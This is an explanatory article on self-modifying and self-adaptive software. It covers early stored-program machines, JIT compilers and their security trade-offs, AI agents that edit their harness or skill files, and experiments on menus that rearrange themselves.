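# Software that rewrites its own code in response to how people use it

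## What it means for software to change its own code from use

Self-modifying software changes its own code after release, without a programmer deciding each change. Often the changes are based on how people use it. The program records what people do, including their clicks, typed inputs, requests, the fields they skip and the errors they trigger. Engineers call these records interaction data, and an automatic procedure uses them to change the program. Programs on the first stored-program computers of the late 1940s already overwrote their own instructions as they ran. Since about 2023 the changes have grown much larger, because language models (AI systems trained on text and code that can write both) can add whole functions to a program while people are using it.

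Programmers write source code, which is human-readable text in a language such as Python or C. OpenSSF's *Source code* (2025), an entry in an open-source security foundation's glossary, defines it as the form of a program that someone would prefer to have for modifying it. A build process converts source code into object code, which is mostly machine code, the numeric instructions that one type of processor carries out. Python and some other languages need no separate build, which makes it easier to add functions to a running program.

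Released software usually changes slowly. Users complain, then a programmer edits the source code, runs a test suite (automatic checks the program must pass) and releases a new version. Self-modifying software automates part, and sometimes all, of this process.

The definition needs a boundary, since nearly every program behaves differently in different circumstances. In *A Conceptual Framework for Adaptation*, Bruni, Corradini and colleagues give the example of a robot whose software has one branching statement: if the load is too heavy, ask for help, otherwise push. They argue that whether this counts as adaptation depends on whether the designers treat the "too heavy" value as control data, the part of a program's data that governs its behaviour. They call a component self-adaptive if it can modify its own control data while running. Because they allow control data to be anything from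 a configuration value to a complete representation of the running program, their definition is not much use without specifying where in that range a given change falls.

### Where a change can land

| Place | What differs afterwards | Example | Does the code change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting | One stored value | A sensor's radio goes from low to high power | No |
| Choice among prepared components | Which ready-made piece runs | A shop shows checkout page B in place of page A | No |
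| Model parameters | The numbers inside a trained model | A feed ranks videos above photos | No |
| Machine code | The processor's instructions, with the source text unchanged | A busy calculation runs faster | Yes |
| Source code | The program text | A form gains a new validity check | Yes |
| Text files that an AI agent reads | Instructions, notes or scripts | A saved procedure for filing expenses | Only if the file holds a script |

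*Composing adaptive software* (McKinley, Sadjadi and colleagues, 2004) distinguishes tuning a program's variables from exchanging whole algorithms or structural parts. It values exchange because an application can then adopt algorithms for problems its developers had not foreseen. That benefit depends on adding new components after the program ships. Switching between components that shipped with the program changes which code runs, but not the code itself.

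Changes to machine code count, even though they don't appear in the source code. Just-in-time (JIT) compilers, which produce machine code while the program runs, are the standard example. Their changes preserve the program's meaning, so it gives the same outputs for the same inputs but runs faster or uses fewer resources.

Recommenders, the systems that choose which posts or products to show someone, are harder to classify. *CS3* (2026) describes a deployed recommender that waits a while to see how users respond to an item, then trains on the logs in real time. New parameters typically reach the live service within an hour, often in about 30 minutes. *Monolith* (2022) reports intervals of minutes for an earlier system. The behaviour of these systems therefore follows use very closely, but the code that fetches items, multiplies numbers and sorts the results stays the same. The Open Source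 Initiative, which maintains the best-known definition of open-source software, lists code and parameters as separate elements of an AI system. On that reading, a recommender that only updates its parameters adapts without rewriting itself.

Retraining may change what users see in a feed more than a month of code edits would, but the new parameters only rearrange what the program can already do. Retraining cannot add a refund button, for example. Code and parameters also change on different schedules. When X published the source code of its feed-ranking system in January 2026, Elon Musk promised a new copy every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). A recommender that updated its parameters once an hour would go through 672 sets of them in that time.

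AI agents add a place for code changes that older software lacked. An agent is a language model run in a loop with tools, so it can act as well as answer. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) notes that the word is now mostly reserved for systems in which the model itself picks the actions and their order. The harness is the ordinary code around the model, which routes messages, calls tools and stores state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an agent as a model plus a harness. *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) cites the documentation of Anthropic's coding tool, in which Claude Code is the harness and Claude is the model inside it. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* treats "agent" and "harness" as near-synonyms for the logic that coordinates user, model and tools.

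An agent also reads text files as it works: standing instructions, notes from earlier sessions, and skill files, which are saved instructions or scripts that it can reuse in later tasks. It can often edit these files itself. Scripts are code, but instructions in English take effect only if the model reads and follows them. *MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives this weakness as a reason for letting agents rewrite the harness as well. Most agents do not do this. According to *Software Self-Extension with SelfEvolve* (2026), self-evolving systems built from several agents typically refine prompts, memory and the use of tools, and generate no new functions during operation. Editing the harness changes source code, and the change can be drastic. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) points out that a harness update can change which tools an agent has, or when its loop stops, while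 the model stays the same.

### From self-adaptive to self-coding systems

Researchers were building programs that adjusted themselves within limits long before language models could write usable code. *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* (Weyns and Andersson, 2023) describes a self-adaptive system as a managed system, which does the work that users care about, and a managing system, which watches the managed system and adjusts it.

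Their example is a network of battery-powered sensors that send readings by radio to a gateway. Each sensor has three power settings. When interference is light and the network must carry 5 packets a second, the managing system uses minimum power, and the batteries last five to eight years. At 20 packets a second it switches to medium power, which still delivers the packets but shortens battery life to three to five years. Under heavier interference it has to use maximum power, and the batteries last one to three years. The system makes these changes without an operator, but only within the range its designers prepared. The network can carry at most 30 packets a second. If its owners come to need 40, the system needs a new mechanism, such as different radio modes, which people ordinarily have to build.

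*The Vision of Self-Evolving Computing Systems* (2022) proposed an intermediate step, in which an "evolution engine" experiments in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the environment, and can bring in new components that people have written elsewhere. In *Toward architecting self-coding information systems*, Falcão, Elberzhager and Vaidhyanathan (2026) instead have the system generate code itself. They define a self-coding information system as one whose software can meet functional or quality requirements by generating the source code of at least one of its own subsystems and using that code while the system is running. They note that earlier work on autonomic computing had foreseen software that applies patches to itself, and that work on self-adaptive systems had included weaving code into a running program, but neither involved generating the code. Adding more settings is not an adequate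 alternative, they explain, because the more configurable a system is, the more complex its architecture becomes.

In the experiment behind their proposal, a system received data in a format it had no converter for. A language model wrote a converter, which the system immediately compiled, deployed, tested and used. An unfamiliar file prompted the new code, rather than users' habits. The definition is therefore broader than self-modification from use in that it does not restrict what may prompt the new code. It is also narrower in that it excludes JIT compilers, which produce no source code. Falcão and colleagues acknowledge that generated code may be hard for human developers to understand, that language models do not give the same output every time, and that the solutions often work without being reliable enough to ship.

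### The loop

Researchers working on self-adaptive systems settled on a control loop with four functions: monitor the system and its surroundings, analyse whether it is meeting its goals, plan an adaptation, and execute it. *Generative AI for Self-Adaptive Systems* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) traces this loop to a 2003 paper by Kephart and Chess. *ReqEvolve* (Fahim and Ferrari, 2026) notes that the classical version tunes parameters, reconfigures components and scales resources but cannot generate code. When the loop can generate code, checking and undoing changes become separate stages, because the program may now do things that nobody prepared for.

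The loop starts when the software records interaction data. Developers choose what to record, and anything they leave out is missing from every later stage. The system then infers a need from the records. For instance, it might infer that a line is faulty because forty people met an error there. A compiler, search procedure or language model then produces a candidate change, which is not yet part of the running program. The system can check the candidate by running the test suite, or by replaying recorded inputs through the old and new versions and comparing the results. A person may also review it. A candidate can pass the test suite and still break something, because the suite covers only what somebody thought to test.

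Installing the new code may require a restart or a hot swap, which replaces a piece of code while the program keeps running. Careful operators send only a small share of users to the new version at first. They watch crash counts, other alarms and an objective, which is the measured quantity that the change ought to improve, such as speed or purchases. If the figures get worse, a rollback returns the program to the last version known to work. A rollback restores only the code, so it can't undo actions the faulty version has already taken, such as sending an email.

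People can keep some control over any of these stages. *The Six Levels of Adaptive Software* (Budd, 2026), a designer's essay, ranks products by who decides on a change. At one level the software only diagnoses and recommends, at the next it repairs narrow failures, and at higher levels it runs its own experiments and installs the winners. A few years ago, industry practice was near the cautious end. *Self-Adaptation in Industry* (2022) surveyed 184 practitioners, 100 of whom had engineered self-adaptive systems, and found that the most common uses were adding or removing computing capacity, tuning, and monitoring. Respondents considered human supervision important for trust.

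### What the records reveal about users

Four kinds of signal can prompt software to change its code: resource use, failures, user behaviour and explicit requests. Resource use, such as running time, memory and battery drain, is the easiest to act on because almost everyone prefers to get the same answer sooner, though it reveals little else about what people want. If a change preserves what the program computes, misreading the usage record wastes some effort but doesn't alter anyone's results.

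A failure is more informative because it shows that somebody tried to do something and could not. The record often includes the input that caused the failure, so a repair procedure can reproduce it. Janus Manager, a program at an Icelandic rehabilitation centre, used such errors to repair itself. But an error record usually lacks the correct output, so a crash count of zero doesn't show that a repair is correct, since code that suppresses the error and returns nothing would achieve the same count.

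User behaviour is plentiful but ambiguous. Budd mentions an introductory step that users consistently skip, and a search box they use because the menus are poor. People may skip a step because it is useless, because they already know what it explains, or because it asks for something they would rather not give. Objectives computed from behaviour are ambiguous too. In Budd's invented checkout, one variant raises the share of visitors who buy but also raises refunds and support calls, so a system that measured only purchases would adopt it.

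Explicit requests are the most direct evidence of what someone wants, but they can often be read in several ways. Fahim and Ferrari use the request "I want to discover people to connect with", which could mean a list of nearby users with similar interests, of past collaborators, or of people active in the same discussions. A request is also evidence only about the person who made it, and other users of the same program may not want the same thing.

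### A field that 94 per cent of people skip

Suppose a freight company's booking form has an optional field for the identification number of dangerous goods. Customers leave it blank in 940 of 1,000 bookings. The other 60 bookings are for goods such as lithium batteries and solvents, for which the law requires the number.

The log supports the narrow claim that about 94 per cent of bookings go through without the field, with a sampling margin of roughly 1.5 percentage points either way. It is also reasonable to infer that most customers spend a moment reading past the field. If that takes two seconds, the 940 spend 1,880 seconds on it between them, a little over half an hour. A system designed to reduce average completion time would have good reason to propose deleting the field.

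The counts don't distinguish this field from one asking how the customer heard about the company, which might also draw 60 answers in 1,000 but which nobody would miss. Collecting 100,000 bookings would shrink the margin of error to about 0.15 points but still wouldn't show why customers filled in the field. Some of the 940 blanks may even be mistakes by customers who should have declared something, and those look the same as the other blanks.

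The saving is also small compared with what the minority could lose. Spread over the 60 customers who need the field, 1,880 seconds is about 31 seconds each, so deleting the field is worthwhile only if an undeclared shipment is less harmful to each of them than losing 31 seconds. A refused parcel is far worse than that, and a fine is worse still.

The later stages of the loop might well fail to stop the deletion. The test suite would catch it only if somebody had written a test for the legal rule. Once the new version was live, completion times would fall and no errors would appear, so nothing would prompt a rollback. Customers would have nowhere to enter the number, so the log would no longer show that any of them needed to. The problem would appear weeks later in the files of a carrier or a regulator, which are not part of the interaction data.

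A better candidate would ask everyone one yes-or-no question about dangerous goods and show the field only to those who answer yes. This change depends on the legal duty, which is not recorded in the clicks, so a developer would have to supply it as a test or a note in the source code. A language model might also infer the field's purpose from its label, but a procedure that only counts blanks could not.

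## 1947–1990s: Self-altering instructions and compilers that learn from running programs

On 20 February 1947 Alan Turing lectured to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine (ACE), a computer that Britain's National Physical Laboratory was planning to build. The ACE would keep its instructions in the same memory as its numbers, so a program could do arithmetic on an instruction. Turing listed "constructing an instruction and then obeying it" among the useful techniques this allowed, and gave an example from division.

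To find 1/a, the program starts with a guess u and repeatedly replaces it with u + u(1 − au). The quantity 1 − au measures the remaining error, and every round squares it. If a is 4 and the guess is 0.2, the error starts at 0.2, falls to 0.04 and then 0.0016, and after four rounds is about 7 parts in a trillion. Turing's limit was 2⁻³¹, or about 466 parts in a trillion, so the program can stop there. To get out of the loop, it computes a number that is 1 if the error is below the limit and 0 otherwise, and adds it to the instruction at the fork. Adding 1 changes the instruction into one that leads out of the loop, while adding 0 leaves it unchanged, so the loop continues.

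Later in the lecture Turing imagined programs that altered themselves much more. After running for some time, a machine might have changed its instructions beyond recognition but still produce the results its makers had wanted, and more efficiently. Turing compared such a machine to a pupil who had learnt a lot from a master and added more by independent work. Altering its own instructions gave a machine a mechanism for learning from experience, but Turing conceded that this "does not get us very far". The machine would also need some way of choosing good alterations. Turing thought it needed contact with people in order to adapt to their standards, and suggested starting with chess because the opponent's moves, which would now count as interaction data, would provide that contact automatically.

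### Programs that rewrote their own addresses

Programmers soon began changing instructions routinely, for a more mundane reason. EDSAC, which began running at Cambridge in 1949, had no convenient way to step through a list of numbers. Each of its instructions, or "orders", took up 17 binary digits: five for the operation, one spare, ten for a memory address and one for the length of the number (Herbert, 2022, *Programming the EDSAC*). The order A 15 F adds the contents of location 15 to the accumulator, the register where EDSAC did its arithmetic. Since the address is part of the order, a loop containing A 15 F adds the same number on every pass.

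Herbert's demonstration program adds up the numbers 1 to 5, which sit in locations 15 to 19. The order that does the adding is in location 2. On each pass, the program:

1. carries out the order in location 2, which at first is A 15 F, and saves the new total;
2. loads that order into the accumulator as though it were a number;
3. adds 2, which raises the address by one because the lowest digit records length, so that A 15 F becomes A 16 F;
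4. writes the altered order back to location 2;
5. subtracts the pattern A 20 F and goes round again if the answer is negative.

After the fifth pass the order reads A 20 F, the subtraction gives zero, and the program stops with a total of 15. Location 2 still holds A 20 F, so if the program were run again without restoring the original order, it would add the end marker in location 20, which isn't part of the list.

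Subroutines, the reusable pieces of program that EDSAC's users kept in a library, relied on a similar trick. A subroutine has to return to whichever program called it, but EDSAC had no built-in way to record the return location. In the method named after David Wheeler, the calling program loads its own order, A m F, into the accumulator and jumps to the subroutine. The subroutine adds the pattern U 2 F and stores the sum as its own last order. The letters stand for numbers, with A as 28 and U as 7. Their sum, 35, becomes 3 when cut to five binary digits, and 3 is the code for E, a jump. The addresses add up to m + 2, the location just after the call, so the subroutine's last order becomes a jump back to that location. By 1951 the library held 87 subroutines, according to Linux Voice's *EDSAC, Dennis Wheeler and the Cambridge connection*.

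Index registers removed the need to rewrite addresses. An index register holds a number that the machine adds to an instruction's address when it carries the instruction out, without changing the stored copy. *B-Line Modification and Subroutines*, a chapter from an early programming guide that calls these registers B-lines, gives the example of adding 100 numbers in locations 100 to 199. With an index register, the stored instruction always refers to location 100, and the register counts from 0 to 99. Engineers invented the index register for the Manchester Mark 1 in 1949, and Herbert notes that EDSAC later adopted it, using the spare digit in each instruction to switch it on. According to Elektor's *Retro computing self modifying code*, stack pointers, which keep track of return addresses among other things, removed the need to rewrite addresses for subroutine calls.

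Programmers then had good reasons to stop writing self-altering code. A printed listing of such a program shows only its starting state, so someone reading Herbert's loop has to work out how many passes have run to know what location 2 does. Later computers ran several people's jobs at once and kept a single copy of a common routine in memory. If two jobs shared that loop, each would advance the address for the other, and both would miss numbers.

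Hardware and operating systems added further obstacles. Processors gained instruction caches, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used instructions. On many processors, a program that overwrites an instruction in main memory may keep running the old copy until it clears the cache, which takes time. Operating systems also began to mark program memory as read-only, so that a faulty program that tried to overwrite its own code would stop instead of silently corrupting itself.

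JIT compilers avoid most of these problems by leaving the existing instructions alone. They write a new version in a different part of memory and switch to it when it is ready. The source code stays the same, so programmers can still read it.

### How a JIT compiler uses the record of a run

An interpreter carries out a program step by step. It can start immediately, but it has to work out what each step means every time that step runs. A compiler first translates the program into machine code, which takes time but makes every later run faster. A conventional compiler finishes before anyone has used the program, so it has no record of how people use the program.

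That was a serious handicap for Self, a research language developed at Stanford and Sun Microsystems. Nearly every operation in Self, even adding two whole numbers, sends a message to an object, and the object's type determines which code responds. For example, a drawing program might ask each shape for its area. A circle and a rectangle need different formulas, and the source code doesn't show which of them people will draw. The program has to look up the right formula at every call, so a compiler has little to simplify.

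Hölzle (1994), in *Adaptive Optimization for SELF*, solved this by delaying time-consuming optimisation. A fast, simple compiler produced the initial code, and an optimising compiler later recompiled the heavily used parts. HotSpot, Sun's system for running Java programs, brought the same approach into mainstream use, using an interpreter for the early stage.

HotSpot counts how often a program enters each method (a named piece of code that other code can call) and how often a loop returns to its start. It compiles a method only after a count passes a threshold, which most methods never reach. Oracle's *The Java HotSpot Performance Engine Architecture* explains that virtually all programs spend the vast majority of their time in a minority of their code. Once a count passes the threshold, HotSpot also examines the methods that made the calls, according to *The Java HotSpot Server Compiler*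 (Paleczny, Vick and Click, 2001). A tiny method may be busy only because a larger one keeps calling it, in which case compiling the two together saves more time. If a method has been looping for a long time, HotSpot can compile it and switch to the new machine code while the loop is still running.

The system also records which types appear at each call. In Self, this record was a by-product of the polymorphic inline cache, which Hölzle, Chambers and Ungar introduced in *Optimizing Dynamically-Typed Object-Oriented Programming Languages with Polymorphic Inline Caches* to avoid repeated lookups. The cache is a small table attached to a call. It stores the code for each type that has appeared there, so it also lists the types that people's work has produced. If an architect uses the drawing program for floor plans, the table at the area call might contain only rectangles.

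The optimising compiler then replaces the call with the rectangle's formula, width times height. This replacement, known as inlining, avoids the overhead of the call, but Oracle gives more weight to the longer stretch of code it gives the compiler to simplify. If the surrounding code has already fetched the width, for example, the processor needn't fetch it again.

The compiler places a guard, a quick check that the shape is a rectangle, in front of the inlined formula. If the architect draws a circle, the guard fails and the program deoptimises, meaning it leaves the fast code and returns to the interpreter, which can handle any shape. HotSpot marks the compiled version as unusable and recompiles the method with the new type in its records.

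Switching back in the middle of a calculation is difficult because the interpreter needs every variable in a particular place, and the optimised code has moved them. The compiler therefore prepares a table showing where each value is at certain points in the program, called safepoints. HotSpot uses the table to rebuild the state that the interpreter would have had at that point. Yee's survey of this technique, called deoptimisation, traces it to debugging in Self. Self programs ran too slowly without heavy optimisation, but optimised code was hard to inspect, so deoptimisation recreated the unoptimised version when a programmer wanted to look at it. Optimisation became the technique's main use only later.

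Some assumptions don't need a guard. If only one class in the running program defines an area formula, every call must use that formula, so HotSpot inlines it and records that the compiled method depends on there being only one. If the program later loads a plug-in that adds a triangle class with its own area formula, HotSpot deoptimises every method that depended on this assumption. The new class isn't visible to code that is already running until that code reaches a safepoint.

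Usage can also determine how a program arranges its data. *Design of the Java HotSpot Client Compiler for Java 6*, by Kotzmann, Wimmer and colleagues, describes an experimental version of HotSpot that counts how often a running program reads each field of its objects, because the pattern depends on how people use the program. It moves objects that are often read together next to each other in memory, then compiles faster code that relies on this arrangement. The largest gain was more than 50 per cent, on a benchmark that handles many objects.

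### What the measurements found

Inline caches alone gave the Self programs a median speedup of 11 per cent. When Hölzle and colleagues used an experimental system to also recompile the programs with the recorded types, the median speedup rose to 27 per cent.

Hölzle's thesis reports a larger improvement from the full design. Programs ran on average 1.5 times as fast as under the previous Self compiler, which was more complex and tried to work out types by analysing the source code. Two medium-sized benchmarks ran about three times as fast as on a commercial system for Smalltalk, a similar language. Large programs ran 1.7 times as fast with type feedback, which uses the usage record, as without it, and made 3.6 times fewer calls.

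The record was a good guide because most calls involved very few types. After optimisation, an inlined call in Self needed an average of 1.08 comparisons to find the right code. If users had mixed circles and rectangles evenly at every call, guards would have failed often or the compiler would have needed to include several formulas each time.

Recompiling a program while someone was using it caused pauses that the user could notice, but it did not change the program's results. During a 50-minute session on an older workstation, Hölzle counted fewer than 200 pauses longer than 200 milliseconds and 21 longer than a second. On a newer machine, 13 pauses exceeded 400 milliseconds.

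The results for HotSpot varied more between programs. Paleczny and colleagues found that inlining based on which classes were loaded almost doubled the speed of one benchmark but made only a minor difference to several others. Kotzmann and colleagues measured a 45 per cent improvement in the Java 6 client version over its predecessor on a standard set of Java benchmarks. Part of that improvement came from changes outside the compiler. The predecessor also used a JIT compiler, so the comparison doesn't show how much faster compiled code is than interpreted code.

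### When compiling pays for itself

Compiling a method takes time that the program could have spent running. Suppose that compiling one method takes 2 milliseconds and reduces each call from 1 microsecond to 0.1 microseconds. Each later call saves 0.9 microseconds, so it takes about 2,222 calls (2,000 ÷ 0.9) to make up the compilation time.

The compiler has a record only of past calls, so a simple rule is to compile the method once it has run 2,222 times. If people stop using the method immediately afterwards, the 2 milliseconds spent compiling it are wasted. If they call it 100,000 times, interpreting every call would take 100 milliseconds, compiling at the outset would take 12, and waiting for the threshold takes 14. In both cases the rule takes 2 milliseconds longer than the best choice made with knowledge of future calls, and for this method it can never do worse than that. A system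 that ships changes to a checkout page has no comparable limit on its losses.

Real systems adjust this rule. The counters in Self decayed over time, so a method qualified only if it had been called often recently. HotSpot offered two compilers because programs differ in how long they run. Kotzmann and colleagues found that the client compiler, designed for desktop programs, compiled code 9 to 16 times faster than the server compiler, which produces better code for programs that run for days. If a slower compiler took 20 milliseconds in the example above and saved another 0.05 microseconds a call, it would take 360,000 calls to recover the additional 18 milliseconds.

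Inlining involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. The client compiler inlines methods smaller than 35 bytes. Kotzmann and colleagues found that raising the limit to 50 bytes lengthened compilation by up to 24 per cent and hardly sped up programs, while lowering it to 6 bytes slowed programs by as much as 20 per cent.

### Why a wrong prediction does little harm

JIT compilers are the most widely deployed form of self-modifying software. They run in every major web browser and in Java systems, though few of their users know they exist. One reason they are so widely deployed is that their objective, speed, is easy to measure with the computer's own clock. The only user need that HotSpot measures is speed in the parts of the program the person uses, although Oracle describes it as adapting to "the user's needs".

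The other reason is that the changes don't alter what the program computes. When a prediction based on past use is wrong, the guard sends the unusual case back to code that handles it. Given the freight company's booking records, a JIT compiler would speed up the code for the common case and keep slower code for the few customers who fill in the dangerous-goods field.

The original program also defines the correct output. An AI agent that edits its own source code, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, has no equivalent standard, because its edits are supposed to change what it does. Engineers check HotSpot's transformations when they build the compiler, and guards check the remaining assumptions during the run, so nobody runs a test suite on each compiled method.

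Preserving a program's meaning takes considerable care, as array checks show. If a program tries to access the eleventh item in an array of ten, Java must report an error at exactly that step. The experimental compiler that Kotzmann and colleagues describe replaces the checks at every step of a loop with one check of the whole range before the loop begins. If the range is too large, execution returns to the interpreter, which runs the loop and reports the error at the right step. Reporting it before the loop would skip the earlier steps, which may do useful work.

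Kotzmann and colleagues also found a case in which the program's behaviour does change. One experimental optimisation avoids creating certain short-lived objects in the main memory area, so deoptimisation has to create them there. If memory runs out at that moment, HotSpot shuts the program down, because the program has no way to handle an error at that point. The researchers consider this rare and suggest preventing it by reserving enough memory in advance.

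### The security cost

A JIT compiler has to write machine code into memory and then have the processor execute it. Operating systems normally keep memory from being writable and executable at the same time, because an attacker who finds a bug that lets them write to such memory could easily run their own code.

The standard defence allows memory to be writable or executable, but not both at once. The compiler writes its code while the region is not executable, then asks the operating system to make it executable and read-only. Changing permissions slows down each compilation. Another design gives the same memory two addresses, one for writing and one for executing, and keeps the writable address secret. This stops working once an attacker discovers that address.

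Neither defence helps if the compiler produces faulty code. Like Java, JavaScript checks each array access, and its compilers remove checks that they can prove unnecessary. If a proof contains a mistake, the fast code may read or overwrite memory beyond the end of the array. Browsers are especially exposed because they compile programs written by strangers. A hostile web page controls both the program and the usage record that the compiler works from. It can call a function thousands of times with harmless values until the browser compiles it, and then supply the value that triggers the mistake.

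Microsoft's browser team reported in *Super Duper Secure Mode* (2021) that about 45 per cent of the publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in V8 after 2019 involved its JIT compiler. V8 is Google's JavaScript engine, used in both Chrome and Edge. The team also cited an analysis by Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, which found that more than half of the Chrome exploits seen in real attacks had used a JIT bug. The team blamed the complexity of JIT compilation, saying that very few people understand the process and that it leaves little room for error. V8 has changed considerably since 2021, so these figures may not hold in 2026.

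Microsoft responded by letting people turn the compiler off. The Record's *Microsoft silently enables Super Duper Secure Mode for Edge* describes a browser setting with a "Balanced" option that disables JIT compilation only on sites new to the user. This keeps familiar sites fast while preventing unfamiliar ones, which are more likely to be hostile, from exploiting the compiler.

Turning off the JIT compiler slows everyday browsing less than benchmarks suggest. According to *Edge Super Duper Secure Mode turns off the JavaScript JIT compiler*, Norman, of the Edge team, reported that benchmark scores fell by as much as 58 per cent but that users rarely noticed a difference in everyday browsing. Among the tests that got worse, pages took about 17 per cent longer to load on average. Start-up times either improved or stayed the same. Power use improved by an average of 15 per cent in some tests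 and worsened by about 11 per cent in others. These results fit the break-even calculation, since many web pages close before their code has run often enough to make up for the time spent compiling it. Edge can offer the switch because the compiler's changes don't alter what a program does.

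## 1985–2008: Menus and interfaces that rearrange themselves

A menu that rearranges itself changes something the user looks at and reaches for many times a day, whereas a JIT compiler can replace much of a program's machine code while the user notices only a change in speed. Most programs with such menus are not self-modifying in the strict sense, because they write no code. They record which commands a person uses, then reorder, copy or hide existing items. They matter because they are the best-tested case of software that changes as people use it. From 1985, researchers timed people using these changing interfaces and asked them afterwards whether they liked them.

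### A telephone directory and a shuffled menu

The first careful test favoured automatic changes. In *Adaptive Personalized Interfaces*, Greenberg and Witten (1985) had people look up names in a large telephone directory through a series of menus. With ten choices per screen, finding one name among 1,000 takes three selections. Their adaptive version used a scheme from Witten, Greenberg and Cleary (1983), *Personalizable Directories*, to shorten the path to the names each person looked up most. If half of someone's lookups were for one name and the first screen offered it directly, the average would fall from three selections to about two.

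People found names faster in the adaptive directory than in a fixed one. Greenberg and Witten conceded that their example was highly constrained but thought it was enough to refute the claim that adaptive interfaces could not work at all.

Mitchell and Shneiderman (1989), in *Dynamic versus static menus*, compared menus in a fixed order with menus that kept the most frequently chosen items at the top. Sixty-three people each completed 12 tasks with each type. Those who started with the changing menus were significantly slower on their first 12 tasks than those who started with the fixed ones. On the second 12, the type of menu made no difference to speed, but 81 per cent of participants preferred the fixed menus.

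### Split menus

Sears and Shneiderman (1994), in *Split Menus*, tried a gentler change, moving as many as four popular items above a dividing line and leaving the rest in their usual order below. The menu changed only once, after a period of recording use.

They tested the idea on font menus at two workplaces. Six people shared four computers at the University of Maryland, and eleven people at NASA each had their own. After four weeks of recording, everyone switched to split menus for five weeks. Average selection times at Maryland fell from 3.0 to 2.2 seconds in Microsoft Word and from 3.6 to 1.5 in MacWrite, another word processor. At NASA they fell from 2.9 to 2.4. Of the 13 people who gave an opinion, nine preferred the split menus and one preferred the old ones. No group kept the old menus for comparison. The researchers also discarded the first fifth of selections after the switch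 as practice, so the figures leave out any slowdown while people got used to the change.

A better-controlled laboratory experiment had 36 people each make 100 selections from each of nine 15-word menus. Three popular words accounted for 60 of every 100 selections. When those words were near the bottom of the alphabetical menu, people took about 17 per cent longer than with a split menu. Splitting the menu made no significant difference when the words were already near the top.

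Sears and Shneiderman also worked out how to predict the gain. In their theory, people know where a popular item is and move the pointer straight to it, so the time grows with the logarithm of the item's position, by about 0.2 seconds for each doubling. To find an unfamiliar item, people read down the list, which takes about 0.04 seconds per position. In the most favourable menu, the popular words were in positions 11, 13 and 15. Moving them to the top should save about 0.35 seconds per selection on average, and pushing the other words down should add about 0.06, for a net gain of just under 0.3 seconds. The measured gain was about 0.25. Other combinations of curves fitted the data about as well, so the experiment is better evidence for the prediction than for the theory of how people search.

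### When the menu keeps changing

In *A Comparison of Static, Adaptive, and Adaptable Menus*, Findlater and McGrenere (2004) tested a split menu that could change after every selection. They based the task on 20 weeks of an administrative assistant's use of Word, but replaced the command names with names of cities, drinks and so on, so that participants couldn't rely on experience with Word. Twenty-seven students made the same 200 selections twice with each of three menus, and the researchers compared their times on the second pass.

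The fixed menu had the four most frequent items at the top. The adaptive menu had two frequent items and two recent ones there. The top of the third menu started empty, and participants could fill it themselves during the break between passes.

The second pass took an average of 307 seconds with the fixed menu, 319 with the menu people arranged themselves and 332 with the adaptive one. The adaptive menu was significantly slower than the fixed one whatever order people used them in. The 22 students who arranged their menus sensibly averaged 301 seconds with them and 302 with the fixed menu. Four of the other five had used the self-arranged menu first, so they hadn't yet seen how much it could help to put popular items at the top. Fifteen students liked the self-arranged menu best, eight the adaptive one and four the fixed one.

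The comparison makes the adaptive menu look worse than it would in an office, because the times for the self-arranged menu leave out setup, which took an average of 142 seconds. Students who arranged their own menus saved about 26 seconds per 200 selections compared with the adaptive menu, so they would need about 1,090 selections to recover the setup time. The assistant made 788 selections from these menus in 20 weeks, and at that rate 1,090 selections would take more than six months.

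The researchers also chose the fixed menu's top items knowing which selections each student was about to make, which no designer knows in practice. On the first pass, the self-arranged menu still had nothing at the top, so it was equivalent to Word's ordinary layout. Students took 411 seconds with that layout, 354 with the adaptive menu and 327 with the ideal fixed one. The figures suggest that the adaptive menu was an improvement on the menus people actually had, although it had the advantage of starting with the ideal items at the top.

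### Copying items instead of moving them

In *Exploring the Design Space for Adaptive Graphical User Interfaces* (2006), Gajos, Czerwinski and colleagues asked whether adaptive interfaces caused trouble because they moved controls. They built three adaptive versions of Word. One copied useful buttons to an extra toolbar and left the originals in place. Another moved buttons out of pop-up menus onto the main toolbar, which shifted the buttons around them. The third highlighted the buttons a user was likely to need in magenta.

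Twenty-six volunteers used all three, along with an unchanging version, to complete flowcharts, sort quotations and edit posters. Completion times showed no reliable advantage for any version because the tasks involved too much thinking, but participants clearly preferred the extra toolbar. In theory, the version that moved buttons should have saved the most clicks, because it promoted only buttons that were hard to reach. Some participants liked finding a promoted button near its old place, while others complained of disorientation when buttons vanished from the pop-up menus. Participants found the highlighting distracting and not very helpful.

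In a second experiment, eight expert users only had to find and press the buttons that the program showed them. They were significantly faster with the extra toolbar than with the unchanging interface. Moving the buttons gave a smaller advantage that was not statistically significant. Sears and Shneiderman had considered copying items in 1994 and expected no benefit, because people scanned the top section anyway. But they were thinking of a single menu, and in Word an extra toolbar can save the user from opening a menu.

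Gajos, Everitt and colleagues (2008), in *Predictability and Accuracy in Adaptive User Interfaces*, then studied separately the effects of predictability and accuracy, which designers often have to trade against each other. They set accuracy, the share of the time that the extra toolbar contained the button the person needed, at 50 or 70 per cent. In the predictable version, the toolbar showed the eight most recently used buttons. In the unpredictable version, its contents changed at random, within limits that kept accuracy at the chosen level, to simulate a machine-learning system whose choices nobody could follow.

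Twenty-three people used every combination of accuracy and predictability. Raising the accuracy from 50 to 70 per cent cut the average time for a set of 60 buttons from 197 to 177 seconds. Predictability did not significantly affect speed, but it raised people's sense of control from 3.7 to 4.7 on a seven-point scale. People found the random toolbar with 70 per cent accuracy more useful and less frustrating than the predictable one with 50 per cent, although the researchers had expected predictability to matter more than accuracy for satisfaction. The timed trials did not include an unchanging interface, so they do not show whether an adaptive toolbar is better than a fixed one.

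### Why the results differ

Sears and Shneiderman changed their menu once, while Findlater and McGrenere's could change after any selection. Gajos and colleagues think this difference largely explains why the same basic design succeeded in 1994 and failed in 2004. Frequent changes keep people from learning where things are. The comparison menu also matters, because an alphabetical menu is easier to beat than one arranged by someone who already knows which items people will select.

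The 1985 directory changed drastically as people used it but still performed better than the fixed version. Gajos and colleagues suggest that with more than a thousand entries, nobody could have learnt the positions well enough for the changes to disrupt them. The participants were also new to the system, and a design that helps beginners may slow down experts.

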